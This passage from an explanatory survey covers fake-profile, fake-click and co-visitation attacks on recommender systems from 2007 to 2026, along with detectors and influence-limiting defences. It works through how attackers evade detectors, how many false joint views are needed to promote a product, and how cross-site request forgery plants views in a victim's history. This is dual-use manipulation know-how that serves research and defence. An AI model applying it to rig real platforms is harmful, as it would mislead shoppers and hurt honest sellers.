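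However, whoever runs the PCA method must choose how many users it flags. In the published comparison of these two methods, the researchers used the exact number of fakes they had inserted, which makes precision and recall equal because every honest user flagged by mistake takes the place of one missed fake. An operator doesn't know the number of fakes. Shams and Leith instead flagged a fixed 10% of users. On MovieLens 100K with nine fake accounts, that would be 95 users, so even if the method found all nine fakes, it would also flag 86 honest people. Researchers were still working on this problem a decade later, when *Detection Of Shilling Attack In Collaborative Filtering Recommender System* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version that doesn't need the number in advance.

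### Why robust statistics didn't help much

If a recommender could learn well from data that includes fake profiles, nobody would need to identify them. Statisticians have long had methods for data with a few extreme errors. *Robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl, 2007) applied one family of these methods, M-estimators, to matrix factorisation.

Ordinary matrix factorisation minimises the sum of squared errors, so a rating three stars from the prediction counts nine times as much as one that is one star away. An M-estimator limits the influence of large errors. In a well-known version by the statistician Peter Huber, errors below a threshold count as usual, while larger ones get a weight equal to the threshold divided by the size of the error. With a threshold of one star, a rating three stars from the prediction gets a weight of one third.

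The researchers concluded that M-estimators "do not add significant stability to recommendation", although their algorithm could make better recommendations than existing algorithms. M-estimators reduce the weight of ratings that are far from the rest, but the ratings from a coordinated attack are close to each other.

Suppose the kettle has ten honest ratings, five of two stars and five of three, and the seller adds twenty fake ratings of five stars. The average rises from 2.5 to 4.17. Huber's method with a one-star threshold gives 4.5, which is even closer to what the seller wants. The fakes are the majority, so the method treats the honest ratings as outliers and reduces their weights to 0.4 for two stars and 0.67 for three. The method helps most with popular products, which need the least protection. If the kettle had started with 200 honest ratings in the same proportions, the twenty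 fakes would have raised the average to 2.73 and Huber's estimate only to 2.6.

RDMA has the same weakness, since fake ratings also change the product averages it relies on. If we ignore any changes to the other products, the twenty fake ratings lower the fake profile's RDMA from 0.065 to 0.009. The honest customer who gave the kettle two stars now scores 0.027, three times as high as the fake profile, and so looks more suspicious.

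Matrix factorisation also helps fake profiles, because training can adjust a fake user's numbers until the model predicts that the user will give the kettle roughly five stars. The error is then small, so an M-estimator has little to correct.

Cheng and Hurley tried a stricter approach, least trimmed squares, in 2010. It ignores the ratings with the largest errors altogether. Si and Li report that it was more robust than M-estimators, but it too depends on the fake ratings being the ones that fit badly. If it discarded ten of the kettle's thirty ratings, it would discard the ten honest ones and estimate five stars from the remaining twenty.

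### How many honest users a detector removes

The table shows how a detector would perform in a shop with 10,000 accounts if it caught 95% of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones.

| Fake accounts | Fakes flagged | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 180 | 84% |

When 1% of accounts are fake, the detector removes about two honest users for every fake, because there are 99 times as many honest users it could wrongly flag. For about 90% of the accounts it removes to be fake, it could wrongly flag only about one honest user in a thousand.

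This makes precision figures hard to compare. Experiments usually set the attack size between 1% and 15% of users, according to Si and Li, and the same detector looks much better at the upper end of that range. A detector can also make predictions less accurate when there is no attack. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre built a filter that split a user's neighbours into two groups at prediction time and dropped one group if the two disagreed enough about the product. On a system that nobody had attacked, the filter raised the average prediction error by about 10%.

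A second check can reduce mistakes. Bryan, O'Mahony and Cunningham (2008) took the ten most suspicious profiles, worked out which product they were probably promoting or demoting, and cleared every suspect who hadn't rated that product or had rated it in the opposite direction. If one in fifty of the 198 wrongly flagged customers had given the kettle a high rating because they liked it, only about four would remain under suspicion, and precision would rise from 32% to about 96%.

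Some honest users are more likely than others to be mistaken for fakes. RDMA is high for someone who loves an obscure film that its few other viewers disliked, the PCA method flags people who share none of the common tastes, and a check on profile length flags people who rate unusually many items. Williams observes that collaborative filtering's ability to serve people with unusual tastes is one of its main strengths, but also makes fakes hard to identify with certainty. Deleting one such person's ratings affects others like them, who may already have few neighbours. Recommendations could therefore get much worse for a small group even if the average error rises by less than 0.05 stars.

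Real people can also act together. In autumn 2008, many video game fans used the retail page for the game *Spore* to protest against its copy-protection software. A detector would find many accounts giving extreme ratings to one product, much as in a demotion attack, even though the fans' complaint was genuine.

The harm from wrongly flagging an account depends on what the operator does with it. Shams and Leith propose excluding suspicious ratings from training but still giving the account recommendations, which is much milder than a ban. Some later systems trained the detector together with the recommender, so that a suspicious rating could count for less instead of being discarded.

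### Evasions known by 2010

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design fake profiles to get past it, which is called an adaptive attack. Williams considered three simple ways to do this in 2006, and each weakens one of the statistics above:

- **Noise injection** adds random amounts to the scores of the other products in the profile. With noise of about one star, the kettle profile's average squared gap would rise from 0.10 to about 1.1, much closer to the honest customer's 1.30.
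- **Target shifting** gives the target four stars instead of five. In the kettle example, this reduces the fake's RDMA from 0.065 to 0.040, and a detector that only looks for top scores would miss the target altogether.
- **User shifting** raises or lowers a group of ratings by a different amount in each profile, so that the fakes resemble each other less.

Williams expected such changes to weaken an attack. The standard recipes worked well because researchers had designed them around the recommendation algorithms, so an attacker who departed from them would probably need more profiles. The larger attack would then be easier to catch in other ways, for example through a sudden burst of ratings for one product.

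In October 2009, at the ACM RecSys session on privacy and security, Cheng and Hurley presented an attack that weakened this argument. It targeted recommenders that group similar users together, and its fake profiles had little in common with each other. This made the profiles easy to hide from the PCA method and also made the attack stronger. On MovieLens, with fake profiles equal to 5% of users, it increased the number of predictions of four stars or more by about 40%, compared with about 10% for an ordinary average attack.

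The average-over-popular attack, another evasion from 2009, was even simpler. It is an average attack that picks its filler items only from the most popular products, which requires hardly any extra knowledge. Its fake profiles overlap with real ones about as much as real ones do with each other, which removes one of the main differences that the PCA method relied on.

Hurley, Cheng and Zhang showed at the same ACM RecSys session that effective attacks could evade every detection method proposed until then, including PCA. They also built a statistical detector that caught these attacks. They left open whether a fake profile could be statistically identical to a real one and still change the recommendations.

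The high detection rates of these years therefore apply to particular attack methods. Nobody outside the retailers knew how closely real attackers followed those methods, because companies were reluctant to reveal weaknesses in their systems. In 2018, Si and Li found that researchers still designed each detector around one or a few types of attack, although an operator can't know in advance which type to expect, or whether there is an attack.

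## Limiting how much any rater can move the system, 2007 to 2016

A detector has to tell fake accounts from real ones, and an attacker can defeat it by changing how the fakes look. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) instead asked how much harm any group of accounts, fake or real, could do. If an operator can keep that harm small enough, an attack isn't worth the trouble and nobody has to identify the attackers.

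Resnick and Sami's 2008 summary of their work, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mentions that a side market already existed around the news site Digg, where people paid to have some of its users vote for their articles. A detector that looks for machine-made profiles could easily miss such votes.

### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami borrowed the idea for the Influence Limiter from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose money according to whether they moved the price in the right direction. When someone rates a product, the recommender records how much that rating changed its prediction for another user, say Alice. If Alice later rates the product, the recommender can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate.

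Each rater has a balance, which starts at c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the operator will accept from them. The balance goes up when a rating reduces the error in Alice's prediction and down when a rating increases it. The limit is that the worst harm a rater's next rating could do must never exceed the balance. In symbols, a rating moves the prediction from p to

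p + β × (q − p)

where q is the prediction the recommender would make without any limit, and β is a fraction between 0 and 1 that is small enough to respect the balance.

Suppose predictions run from 0 (Alice will dislike the product) to 1 (Alice will like it), and error is squared error. The simplest safe choice is then to set β equal to the balance, up to a maximum of 1. The operator wants to limit the total damage from ten fake accounts to one unit, so each balance starts at 0.1. Every product starts with a prediction of 0.5, and without a limit, a favourable rating would raise it to 1. In the table, two raters behave identically at first, and then one praises the mediocre kettle.

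| Rating | Balance before | Prediction after the rating | Alice's verdict | Change in squared error | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, by either rater | 0.100 | 0.550 | Likes it | −0.048 | 0.148 |
| Second, by either rater | 0.148 | 0.574 | Likes it | −0.068 | 0.216 |
| Third, honest rater praises a good toaster | 0.216 | 0.608 | Likes it | −0.096 | 0.312 |
| Third, attacker praises the kettle | 0.216 | 0.608 | Dislikes it | +0.120 | 0.096 |

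The attacker's two honest ratings reduced Alice's errors by a total of 0.116, and the dishonest one increased them by 0.120, so the net damage over the three products is 0.004. An attacker who lied from the start could do more net damage, but never more than the initial balance of 0.1, because each lie would reduce the balance and so weaken the next lie.

Resnick and Sami proved in general that n fake accounts can't cause more than c of net damage, summed over all products, whatever the order of the ratings. The proof assumes that the attacker has at most n accounts and that Alice gives her own honest verdicts, since the balances depend on them. It doesn't assume anything about how many of the other raters are honest. Under these limits, a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

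However, the guarantee covers net damage to one user, or to one group of users who receive the same recommendations. A shop with a million separately served customers could suffer up to c of damage for each of them. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might enter ratings that do little harm now but distort the predictions the recommender makes after more ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami left this as an open problem. They considered it a more serious threat for recommenders than for markets, because many recommenders use well-known algorithms whose future behaviour an attacker can predict.

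### What the limits cost honest raters

The recommender has no way to identify honest raters in advance, so it has to ignore most of what every newcomer contributes. In the example above, an honest rater needs seven accurate ratings in a row before the balance reaches 1 and the limit no longer reduces the rater's influence. To withstand a thousand fake accounts instead of ten, the operator starts every balance at 0.001, and the same rater needs 19 accurate ratings. For a million fake accounts, the rater needs 36.

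The number grows slowly because an accurate rating multiplies a small balance by about 1.5. Resnick and Sami proved that the Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) of information from each genuine rater, across all their ratings. This initial loss is small for someone who rates hundreds of products, but a customer who only ever rates three may have almost no influence.

They then proved that any recommender with the same guarantee must also, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who guess at random. If a thousand accounts each guess whether Alice will like each of ten products, about one of them will be right every time by luck. After ten ratings, the recommender therefore can't safely treat a perfect record as a sign of knowledge. With a million guessing accounts, the same is true after about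 twenty ratings. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough to trust, so a recommender that is safe against all of them must ignore every rater.

### DSybil

In 2009 Yu, Shi and colleagues published *DSybil*, a defence against Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one party secretly controls. An attacker may create an unlimited number of them over time. The researchers designed it for sites like Digg, where a reader finds each article either good or bad and reads many articles a day. It uses only favourable votes, and keeps a separate trust score for each voter on behalf of each reader. For Alice, it works as follows:

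1. Every voter starts with zero trust.
2. An article qualifies if the trust scores of its voters add up to at least 1. DSybil recommends any qualifying article, or a random one if none qualifies.
3. If Alice likes a randomly chosen article, the voters for it who have no trust share half a point equally. DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the article.
4. If Alice likes an article that had already qualified, nobody's trust changes.
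5. If Alice dislikes an article, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

The fourth rule stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for articles that Alice would have found anyway. Yu and colleagues showed that if voters gained trust from every good article, the number of bad recommendations could grow in proportion to the number of fake accounts. With the rule, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts. If one honest voter and 999 fakes are the first to vote for a good article, each gets 0.0005 points, and the honest voter needs 11 doublings to reach a score of 1. With ten billion fakes, the honest voter needs 35 doublings.

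The guarantee depends on a few honest voters with tastes like Alice's, whom Yu and colleagues call guides. Alice reads at most on the order of D × log M bad articles, where D is the number of guides needed to cover a good part of the articles she would like, such as 60%, and M is the largest number of Sybil votes on any one article. Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

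They tested the assumption about guides on a year of Digg data, with 496,622 users and about 45 million votes on 36,103 articles. Even if only one user in a hundred shared Alice's taste, fewer than five guides covered 60% of the articles. So few were enough because some people vote far more than others. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 guides. The number needed stayed at around five when they removed the 100 heaviest voters, so the result doesn't depend on those 100 users.

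DSybil limits how many fake accounts can vote on one article, so it doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's proof that nobody can withstand unlimited fake accounts. When an article gets more than, say, a billion votes, every voting account has to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week. Yu and colleagues calculated that an attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on an article.

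At that level of attack, at most about 12% of the articles DSybil recommended to Alice would be bad, even though each article had only 1,239 honest votes on average. If Alice had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, the limit would fall to about 6%, and after a month to about 4%. The researchers calculated these limits from their theorem and Digg's voting records. They treated every real article as good and added an equal number of invented bad ones, so random choice would have given Alice 50% bad articles.

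The same analysis shows that the loss would fall to about a tenth if each honest person voted ten times as often, but only slightly if there were ten times as many honest people with the same voting habits. This is a disadvantage for a shop where most customers rate one or two products, however many customers it has. Yu and colleagues also say that DSybil isn't yet suitable for Amazon or Netflix, where users expect recommendations on a finer scale than good or bad.

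### Nearest neighbours and linear algorithms

The two defences described so far keep a record of how useful each rater has been. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009; journal version 2010) studies whether some prediction methods resist fake profiles without such a record.

They first explained why nearest-neighbour methods do badly. In their example, honest users all agree about every product, but each has rated only some of them. The attacker copies every honest profile and fills in its gaps with wrong ratings. As a user named Alice rates more products, fewer honest users match all of her ratings, but each one who does has a fake copy that matches equally well. So when the recommender predicts her next rating, a third of her closest neighbours can be wrong. For half of the products, the prediction is 2/3 when it should be 1, and it stays at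 2/3 however many ratings Alice supplies.

Yan and Van Roy compared this with what they call linear algorithms. A linear algorithm that learns from a mixture of honest and fake profiles produces a weighted average of what it would have learned from each set alone. Suppose 10% of the profiles are fake, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the honest pattern. If each of Alice's ratings is twice as likely under the honest pattern as under the fake one, the odds double with each rating. After five ratings they are 288 to 1, and the fake profiles have almost no effect on the algorithm's predictions for her.

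For any linear algorithm, the average distortion that fake profiles can cause is at most

√( ln(1/(1 − r)) / 2k )

where r is the share of profiles that are fake and k is the number of products Alice has rated. The distortion is the root-mean-square change in her predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit holds even if the attackers cooperate and know every honest rating.

| Products Alice has rated | Limit with 10% fake profiles | Limit with 50% fake profiles |
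|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Yan and Van Roy illustrate this with a recommender that correctly predicts likes and dislikes 80% of the time. If 10% of profiles were fake, it could still be right 75% of the time if it required each new user to rate at least 21 products first, which few shops could do.

The kettle seller also needs to distort only the kettle's prediction, not the average. Yan and Van Roy say they offer no guarantee for any particular product, and their formula allows all of the distortion to fall on one item. With 10% fake profiles, that item's prediction could be off by about 0.23, or nearly one star on a five-star scale, even if Alice had rated a thousand products.

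Yan and Van Roy tested the theory on 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films, adding fake profiles that promoted half of the films and made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training profiles. They compared a nearest-neighbour method with a linear algorithm and with another that becomes nearly linear as data accumulates. For users with long rating histories, both alternatives had much less distortion than the nearest-neighbour method and stayed within the theoretical limit. With enough ratings per user, they were also more accurate when there was no attack. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system, and Yan and Van Roy weren't proposing that anyone deploy them. Later work, such as *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023), provided proofs that cover individual recommendations from trained models.

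### Christiano's reputation protocol

The Influence Limiter and DSybil work best when Alice hears from the same raters many times. In a huge marketplace, she may rarely get advice from the same person twice. Christiano designed a protocol for this situation in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) and presented it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2016.

The protocol doesn't choose products for Alice. When she is considering one, it gives a probability that she should go ahead, and afterwards she reports how good or bad the result was. A table holds a probability P for every pairing of a user with a product. All of them start at 1, so at first everyone tries everything. After each report, a learning algorithm adjusts the table by the rule

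new P = P − C × P + J × (1 − P)

where C measures how strongly the algorithm wants to separate the pair and J how strongly it wants to bring them together. If P is 0.8, a C of 0.25 with no J lowers it to 0.6, and a J of 0.25 with no C raises it to 0.85. The algorithm updates the whole table at once, so a report from a stranger can affect Alice's probabilities through a long chain of people with tastes in common.

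Under Christiano's theorem, honest users do nearly as well as if they had known the best set of products from the beginning and used only those. The shortfall is on the order of ρ × ∛(N × T²), where N is the number of users and products, T is the number of interactions, and ρ is the largest possible gain or loss from one interaction. The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, so horror fans and romance fans each get it without anyone having to sort them into groups.

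Each additional dishonest participant adds to the shortfall, but the harm each one does grows more slowly than the number of interactions. If everyone interacts eight times as much, the harm per dishonest participant only quadruples. Christiano also proved that some harm is unavoidable, because honest users must have a certain number of bad experiences before anyone can statistically identify the source.

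Christiano describes the protocol as "far from practical". In a simple example where users do each other favours, the guarantee could take tens of thousands of interactions per user to become useful, although better bounds might reduce that to hundreds. The limits on harm are also too weak to discourage an attacker who can create many accounts. Christiano suggested that newcomers could pay a deposit large enough to cover the damage they might do, and get it back if they behaved well.

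### New products, missing verdicts and bought accounts

New products were the easiest targets for the fake profiles of the early 2000s. The Influence Limiter protects them only if the operator has planned for enough fake accounts. With starting balances of 0.1, as in the example above, a hundred new accounts could lift a new kettle's prediction from 0.5 almost to 1, but with balances of 0.001 they could lift it only to about 0.55. But if an excellent kettle's first genuine customers are also new raters, their praise counts for little too. DSybil has a similar gap. It guarantees that Alice finds enough good articles, but she may never see a good one that none of her guides voted for. In Christiano's model, a new product starts with full trust, so a seller might escape a bad record by listing the same kettle again under another name.

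All three methods that track past behaviour need someone to report what happened. This takes minutes for news articles, but a kettle may take a year to break, and most buyers never leave a rating. Suppose the attacker with a balance of 0.216 praises fifty bad kettles before Alice has tried any of them. If the recommender checks the same balance fifty times without setting any of it aside, total damage could be about 6 units instead of the promised 0.1. The recommender could reserve part of the balance for each pending rating, but honest raters would then have to wait longer for their influence. Christiano acknowledges a similar problem, in which losses grow at least in proportion to the number of simultaneous interactions.

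Demotion is harder to correct because it keeps users from trying the product and rating it themselves. If fake ratings push a good toaster to the bottom of Alice's list, she probably won't buy it, so the recommender won't get the rating that would show the fake ones were wrong. Resnick and Sami list adjusting for this kind of selection bias among the problems they hadn't solved.

A seller can also buy an account with a good history. In the earlier example, a rater has full influence over Alice's predictions after seven accurate ratings. If the seller then buys the account and praises the kettle, the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 1. This adds 0.75 to the squared error, but the seven earlier ratings removed 0.97, so the theorem still holds. Alice has benefited overall, even though the seller got the higher prediction they bought the account for.

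DSybil counts bribed and stolen accounts as Sybils, so its guarantee covers them. A single voter's trust always stays below 2, and it halves after a bad recommendation. One bought account can therefore get at most one bad article recommended to a reader before it needs help from other accounts. But DSybil keeps separate scores for each reader. If 50,000 readers trust the same prolific voter, whoever buys that account could get one bad article recommended to all of them.

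### Use on working platforms

None of these four projects reported that a commercial service had adopted its method. The National Science Foundation (2008) funded the Michigan work until 2012 with a $465,013 grant. The plan covered theory, simulations, public software and tests on existing datasets, but no trial on a live service. Yu and colleagues built DSybil as a Java toolkit and left its use on real sites such as Digg for future work. A platform could still be using something similar, since companies seldom publish their defences.

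*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) continues this research, with science as its test case. But shops face much the same obstacles as in 2007. A shop would have to give new customers almost no influence over what others see, and keep a separate record of how useful each rater had been to each shopper or group of shoppers. A cap on how much any account can contribute is far easier to run, although it gives established raters no more influence than new ones.

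## Clicks, co-views and dislike buttons on working platforms, 2013 to 2026

A cap on what each account can contribute doesn't limit visitors who have no account, and some shops and video sites also base recommendations on what those visitors look at. On Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, recommendations based on past behaviour bring in most of the traffic and revenue, according to the survey *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024).

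Behaviour is also cheap to fake. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, found underground sellers offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15. *Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* describes online merchants who hire real people to search for a product, click on it and save it to their favourites, a signal that many shopping search engines use in ranking. These workers are ordinary shoppers most of the time, so their accounts have genuine histories.

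Honest behaviour is hard to interpret too. *Clicks can be Cheating* (2020) points out that people click on an attractive title or picture and then find the product disappointing, so a click with no further activity after it isn't evidence of fraud. Views can't count against a product, so an attacker who wants to hurt a rival's product has to push other products above it.

### How "viewed together" lists work

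Many shops show a list with a title like "People who viewed this also viewed". This is item-to-item recommendation based on joint views, or co-visits, instead of ratings. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, give the formula that Amazon has published, which is the cosine similarity

s(i,j) = v(i,j) / √( v(i) × v(j) )

Here v(i,j) is the number of visitors who viewed both products i and j, and v(i) and v(j) are the numbers who viewed each one. Without the division, best-sellers would appear on nearly every list.

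In an invented example, a popular food mixer has 10,000 views, a mediocre kettle has 100, and five visitors viewed both. A toaster is last on the mixer's recommendation list. The kettle seller then creates 200 fake joint views of the mixer and the kettle, and the shop counts each one as a separate visitor.

| Product | Own views | Joint views with the mixer | Similarity to the mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
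| Kettle, before | 100 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Toaster, before | 5,000 | 500 | 0.071 |
| Kettle, after | 300 | 205 | 0.117 |
| Toaster, after | 5,000 | 500 | 0.070 |

The kettle replaces the toaster, and everyone who looks at the mixer now sees the kettle. 94 false joint views would have been enough. If the kettle had started with 10,000 views, the seller would have needed 728, so the formula makes products with few views easier to promote.

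YouTube's published formula left out the square root, which favours obscure items even more. In this example, six false joint views would put the kettle ahead of the toaster. YouTube also excluded videos with very few views from its lists, so an attacker first had to raise the target's view count above that minimum.

### Adding false views to one person's history

Xing and colleagues changed what a single person saw by adding false views to that person's history. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a hidden request to another site. Because the request came from the victim's own browser, YouTube recorded it as a view by the victim. The attack needs no fake accounts, and limiting how much one user can influence others wouldn't stop it.

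The researchers started with new YouTube accounts. They picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 videos from each. For each channel, they planted views of videos that YouTube already associated with the promoted ones, then opened 114 test videos and checked the suggestions. Two of the suggestions beside each test video depended on the viewer's history, and promoted videos filled both places every time.

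The researchers also uploaded two three-minute videos of their own and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. Each video got fewer than 70 views, but this was enough for YouTube to associate them. When the researchers planted a view of one video in a new account's history, YouTube recommended the other.

Real accounts were more resistant. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside all three videos they chose to watch. Among the ten volunteers who let the researchers look at their histories, accounts with more past views were generally more resistant. Exceptions included an account with almost 3,500 past views, on which the attack worked nearly 80% of the time.

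On Amazon, the attack put about 78% of 3,200 best-selling products on the victim's home page. It worked much less well for obscure products, because Amazon had few records of people buying them with other items. The kettle seller would have to create those associations first, for example by faking joint views.

Xing and colleagues limited the risk to other people by using new accounts or volunteers. They promoted only one channel to the volunteers and didn't change Amazon purchase histories, since that might have had unintended consequences. They didn't establish how long the effect on YouTube lasted, although videos that volunteers had watched two weeks earlier were still influencing their recommendations.

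A site can block this attack by accepting only requests that carry a secret token from its own pages. But then it can't learn from what people do on other sites, which some services want to do for personalisation. YouTube could also have compared the reported viewing time with the length of the video. Xing and colleagues called their attacks fragile, and their success rates apply to the services as they were in 2013.

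### False joint views on five services

Yang, Gong and Cai tried to change the lists that all visitors see on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each service they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote, and ran the attacks for three weeks from one computer.

An attacker with a limited number of false views must choose which pages to target. Suppose the kettle seller can generate 500 false joint views. Getting onto the page of a product with 10,000 visitors takes 400 of them, and getting onto one with 3,000 visitors takes 100. Five of the smaller pages reach 15,000 visitors, while the large page plus one small one reaches 13,000. The researchers solved this problem with linear programming, a standard method for getting the best result from limited resources.

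The calculation needs the number of times each pair of products was viewed together, which services don't publish. The researchers estimated it from the public lists and from view counts where a site showed them. They stopped adding false views to a page once the target appeared there. In a simulated shop with 100,000 products, an attacker who could see only the lists and the number of reviews still gained almost a third as much exposure as one who knew everything.

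On YouTube, each promoted video appeared on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, which together had more than 600,000 views. The attack worked on over half of its target pages. A promoted restaurant on Yelp reached the lists of more than 20 others, even though each list had only three entries. On LinkedIn, the average gain was about 15 lists. The attack succeeded less often on eBay than on YouTube, partly because eBay doesn't show view counts and the researchers wasted fake views on failed attempts.

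Demotion took more false views than promotion, because the attacker had to lift several rivals past the target. The demotion results are also harder to interpret, because the researchers counted a success whenever the target disappeared from a list, and some targets might have disappeared without the attack. For both attacks, they measured places on lists, not clicks or sales.

The researchers kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and followed the companies' rules for testing vulnerabilities. Their university classed the work as exempt from ethics review. They acknowledged that real users would see some recommendations because of the experiment, and said they knew of no way to get the results without affecting the live systems. The YouTube targets were existing videos, so the experiment also slightly affected the people who had uploaded them.

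The experiment suggested several defences. eBay gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, which forced the researchers to create accounts. Once a product had sold more than about five times in a certain period, Amazon replaced its list of products viewed together with a list of products bought together. The researchers didn't attack the purchase-based lists because buying the products would have cost too much. In the simulation, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attacker's gain by about 40%, while still letting users see roughly how popular an item was.

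### False clicks on Taobao

Some of the little published evidence about attacks by real sellers comes from Alibaba's marketplace. In the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, a group of accounts clicks on several popular products and one poor product. The recommender then associates the poor product with the popular ones and shows it to people who look at them. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) described the attack and a way to detect it in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*. They said they knew of no earlier research on detecting it.

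Their method, RICD, treats the log as a network that links customers to the products they clicked. It looks for groups of accounts and products in which nearly every account has clicked on nearly every product. Suppose fifty accounts clicked on the same four best-sellers and on the mediocre kettle. Plenty of honest customers click on best-sellers, but few would also click on the same obscure kettle.

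Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Alibaba, compared RICD with their own neural network, GFDN, in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*. GFDN combines the pattern of clicks with other information about customers and products, and learns from examples that people have labelled. They also tested a simple activity cut-off, which repeatedly removes customers who clicked on few products and products that few customers clicked on, then treats every remaining click as false. They used one dataset from Taobao, with about 3.1 million links between customers and products, and another from a public fraud detection competition.

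| Method | Precision, Taobao | Recall, Taobao | Precision, competition | Recall, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICD | 48% | 100% | 39% | 62% |
| Best activity cut-off | 84% | 78% | 51% | 84% |
| GFDN | 93% | 98% | 62% | 88% |

More than half of the links that RICD flagged on Taobao were legitimate, and the simple cut-off had higher precision on both datasets. However, the researchers reported the best of the many cut-offs they tried, and an operator couldn't identify the best one without labelled data.

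GFDN's scores on Taobao are impressive, but they depend heavily on the labels. Experts had labelled only about 4% of the links, and about 15% of those were fraudulent. The published scores imply that GFDN wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the legitimate links. If it had the same error rates on all of Taobao, and 1% of links there were fraudulent, about 42% of the links it flagged would be fraudulent. The scores also exclude any fraud that the experts missed. If the experts tended to find fraud by examining tightly connected groups, that would help explain how RICD found all the fraud they labelled.

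As with earlier detectors, sellers who know how these work can adapt. For example, each account could click on a different set of popular products, so that the accounts have only the target product in common.

### What a "Not Interested" button can guarantee

Some services let people reject a recommendation with a button such as "Not Interested", which gives the recommender the negative signal that clicks lack. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, designed a video recommender that uses these rejections to limit unwanted recommendations. It comes with a guarantee that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the videos in a person's list will be unwanted. It works in four steps:

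1. A model estimates how likely each user is to reject each video.
2. The recommender removes every video whose estimated risk is above a cut-off. It fills the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not rejected.
3. The operator tries different cut-offs on the records of a separate group of users, called the calibration group, and measures what share of each list those users rejected.
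4. The operator chooses the mildest cut-off for which Q/(Q+1) × R + 1/(Q+1) is at most α.

Q is the number of users in the calibration group, R is the average share of their lists that they rejected, and α is the largest average share the operator will accept. The term 1/(Q+1) covers the case where the next user rejects everything. The guarantee holds even if the model's estimates are poor, but it depends on future users being like the calibration group.

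De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied what happens when some people in the calibration group coordinate their rejections. They proved that the average unwanted share for everyone else is then at most

α − K × r / (Q+1)

or zero if this is negative. K is the number of attackers, and r is the share of their lists that they reject. Suppose there are 999 people in the calibration group and the operator accepts 2% unwanted videos. If ten attackers reject everything they see, the recommender has to hold honest users' unwanted share to 1%. With twenty attackers, it has to be zero.

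The attack makes the guarantee stricter but invalidates the assumption that a rejection in the calibration group shows what other people would dislike. The recommender removes far more videos than honest users want, and the guarantee doesn't cover the quality of those that remain.

Attackers do the most damage by rejecting videos that hardly anyone dislikes. The recommender removes those last, so the attackers' rejections count unless its cut-off is very strict.

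The researchers tested this on records from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, whose users rarely press the button. They simulated the attackers and aimed to reduce unwanted videos by 25%. Forty attackers, or 1% of the calibration group, who rejected no more than 1% of the videos they saw, reduced recommendation quality for other users by up to 20%. The researchers measured quality with nDCG, which is higher when the videos a person wants are nearer the top of the list.

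This worst case requires attackers to know the recommender's internal risk estimates. When about eight attackers each rejected 10% of their videos, quality fell by about 10% if they knew the estimates. It fell by only about 2% if they instead used public like counts and rejected the most-liked videos. Under the strongest attack, up to 80% of the recommendations were videos that people had already watched.

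The attack couldn't single out a type of video. Attackers who rejected only videos with a particular tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than attackers who rejected the same share of videos at random. A creator therefore couldn't use the attack to suppress a competitor's videos, but a rival platform might want to use it to make the whole service worse.

As a remedy, De Toni and colleagues propose a separate cut-off for each user, based only on that user's own rejections, so an attacker can spoil only their own recommendations. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed about 99% of the repeated videos.

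But one person provides much less data than a whole population. Even if someone has never rejected a video, the formula needs at least 99 records from that person before it can guarantee a limit of 1%, and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. De Toni and colleagues suggest that new users could start with a preset cut-off or borrow one from similar users. Borrowing could bring the original problem back, because attackers could make their accounts resemble their targets' accounts.

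All of these results come from simulating a proposed system, and the researchers describe the simulation as an audit before deployment. They also warn that a few honest people who press the button very often could have much the same effect as attackers. Some users press it because they are tired of seeing the same things, but the recommender would then show them more repeats.

### Fans and workers who coordinate openly

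People also organise in public to change what a recommender does. De Toni and colleagues mention fans of the Brazilian singer Anitta, who helped push a song to the top of Spotify's global chart, and players who flood the games shop Steam with negative reviews in protest. In the #DeclineNow movement, gig workers coordinated to change how a platform's algorithm treated them. Some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts so that their criticism doesn't count as engagement.

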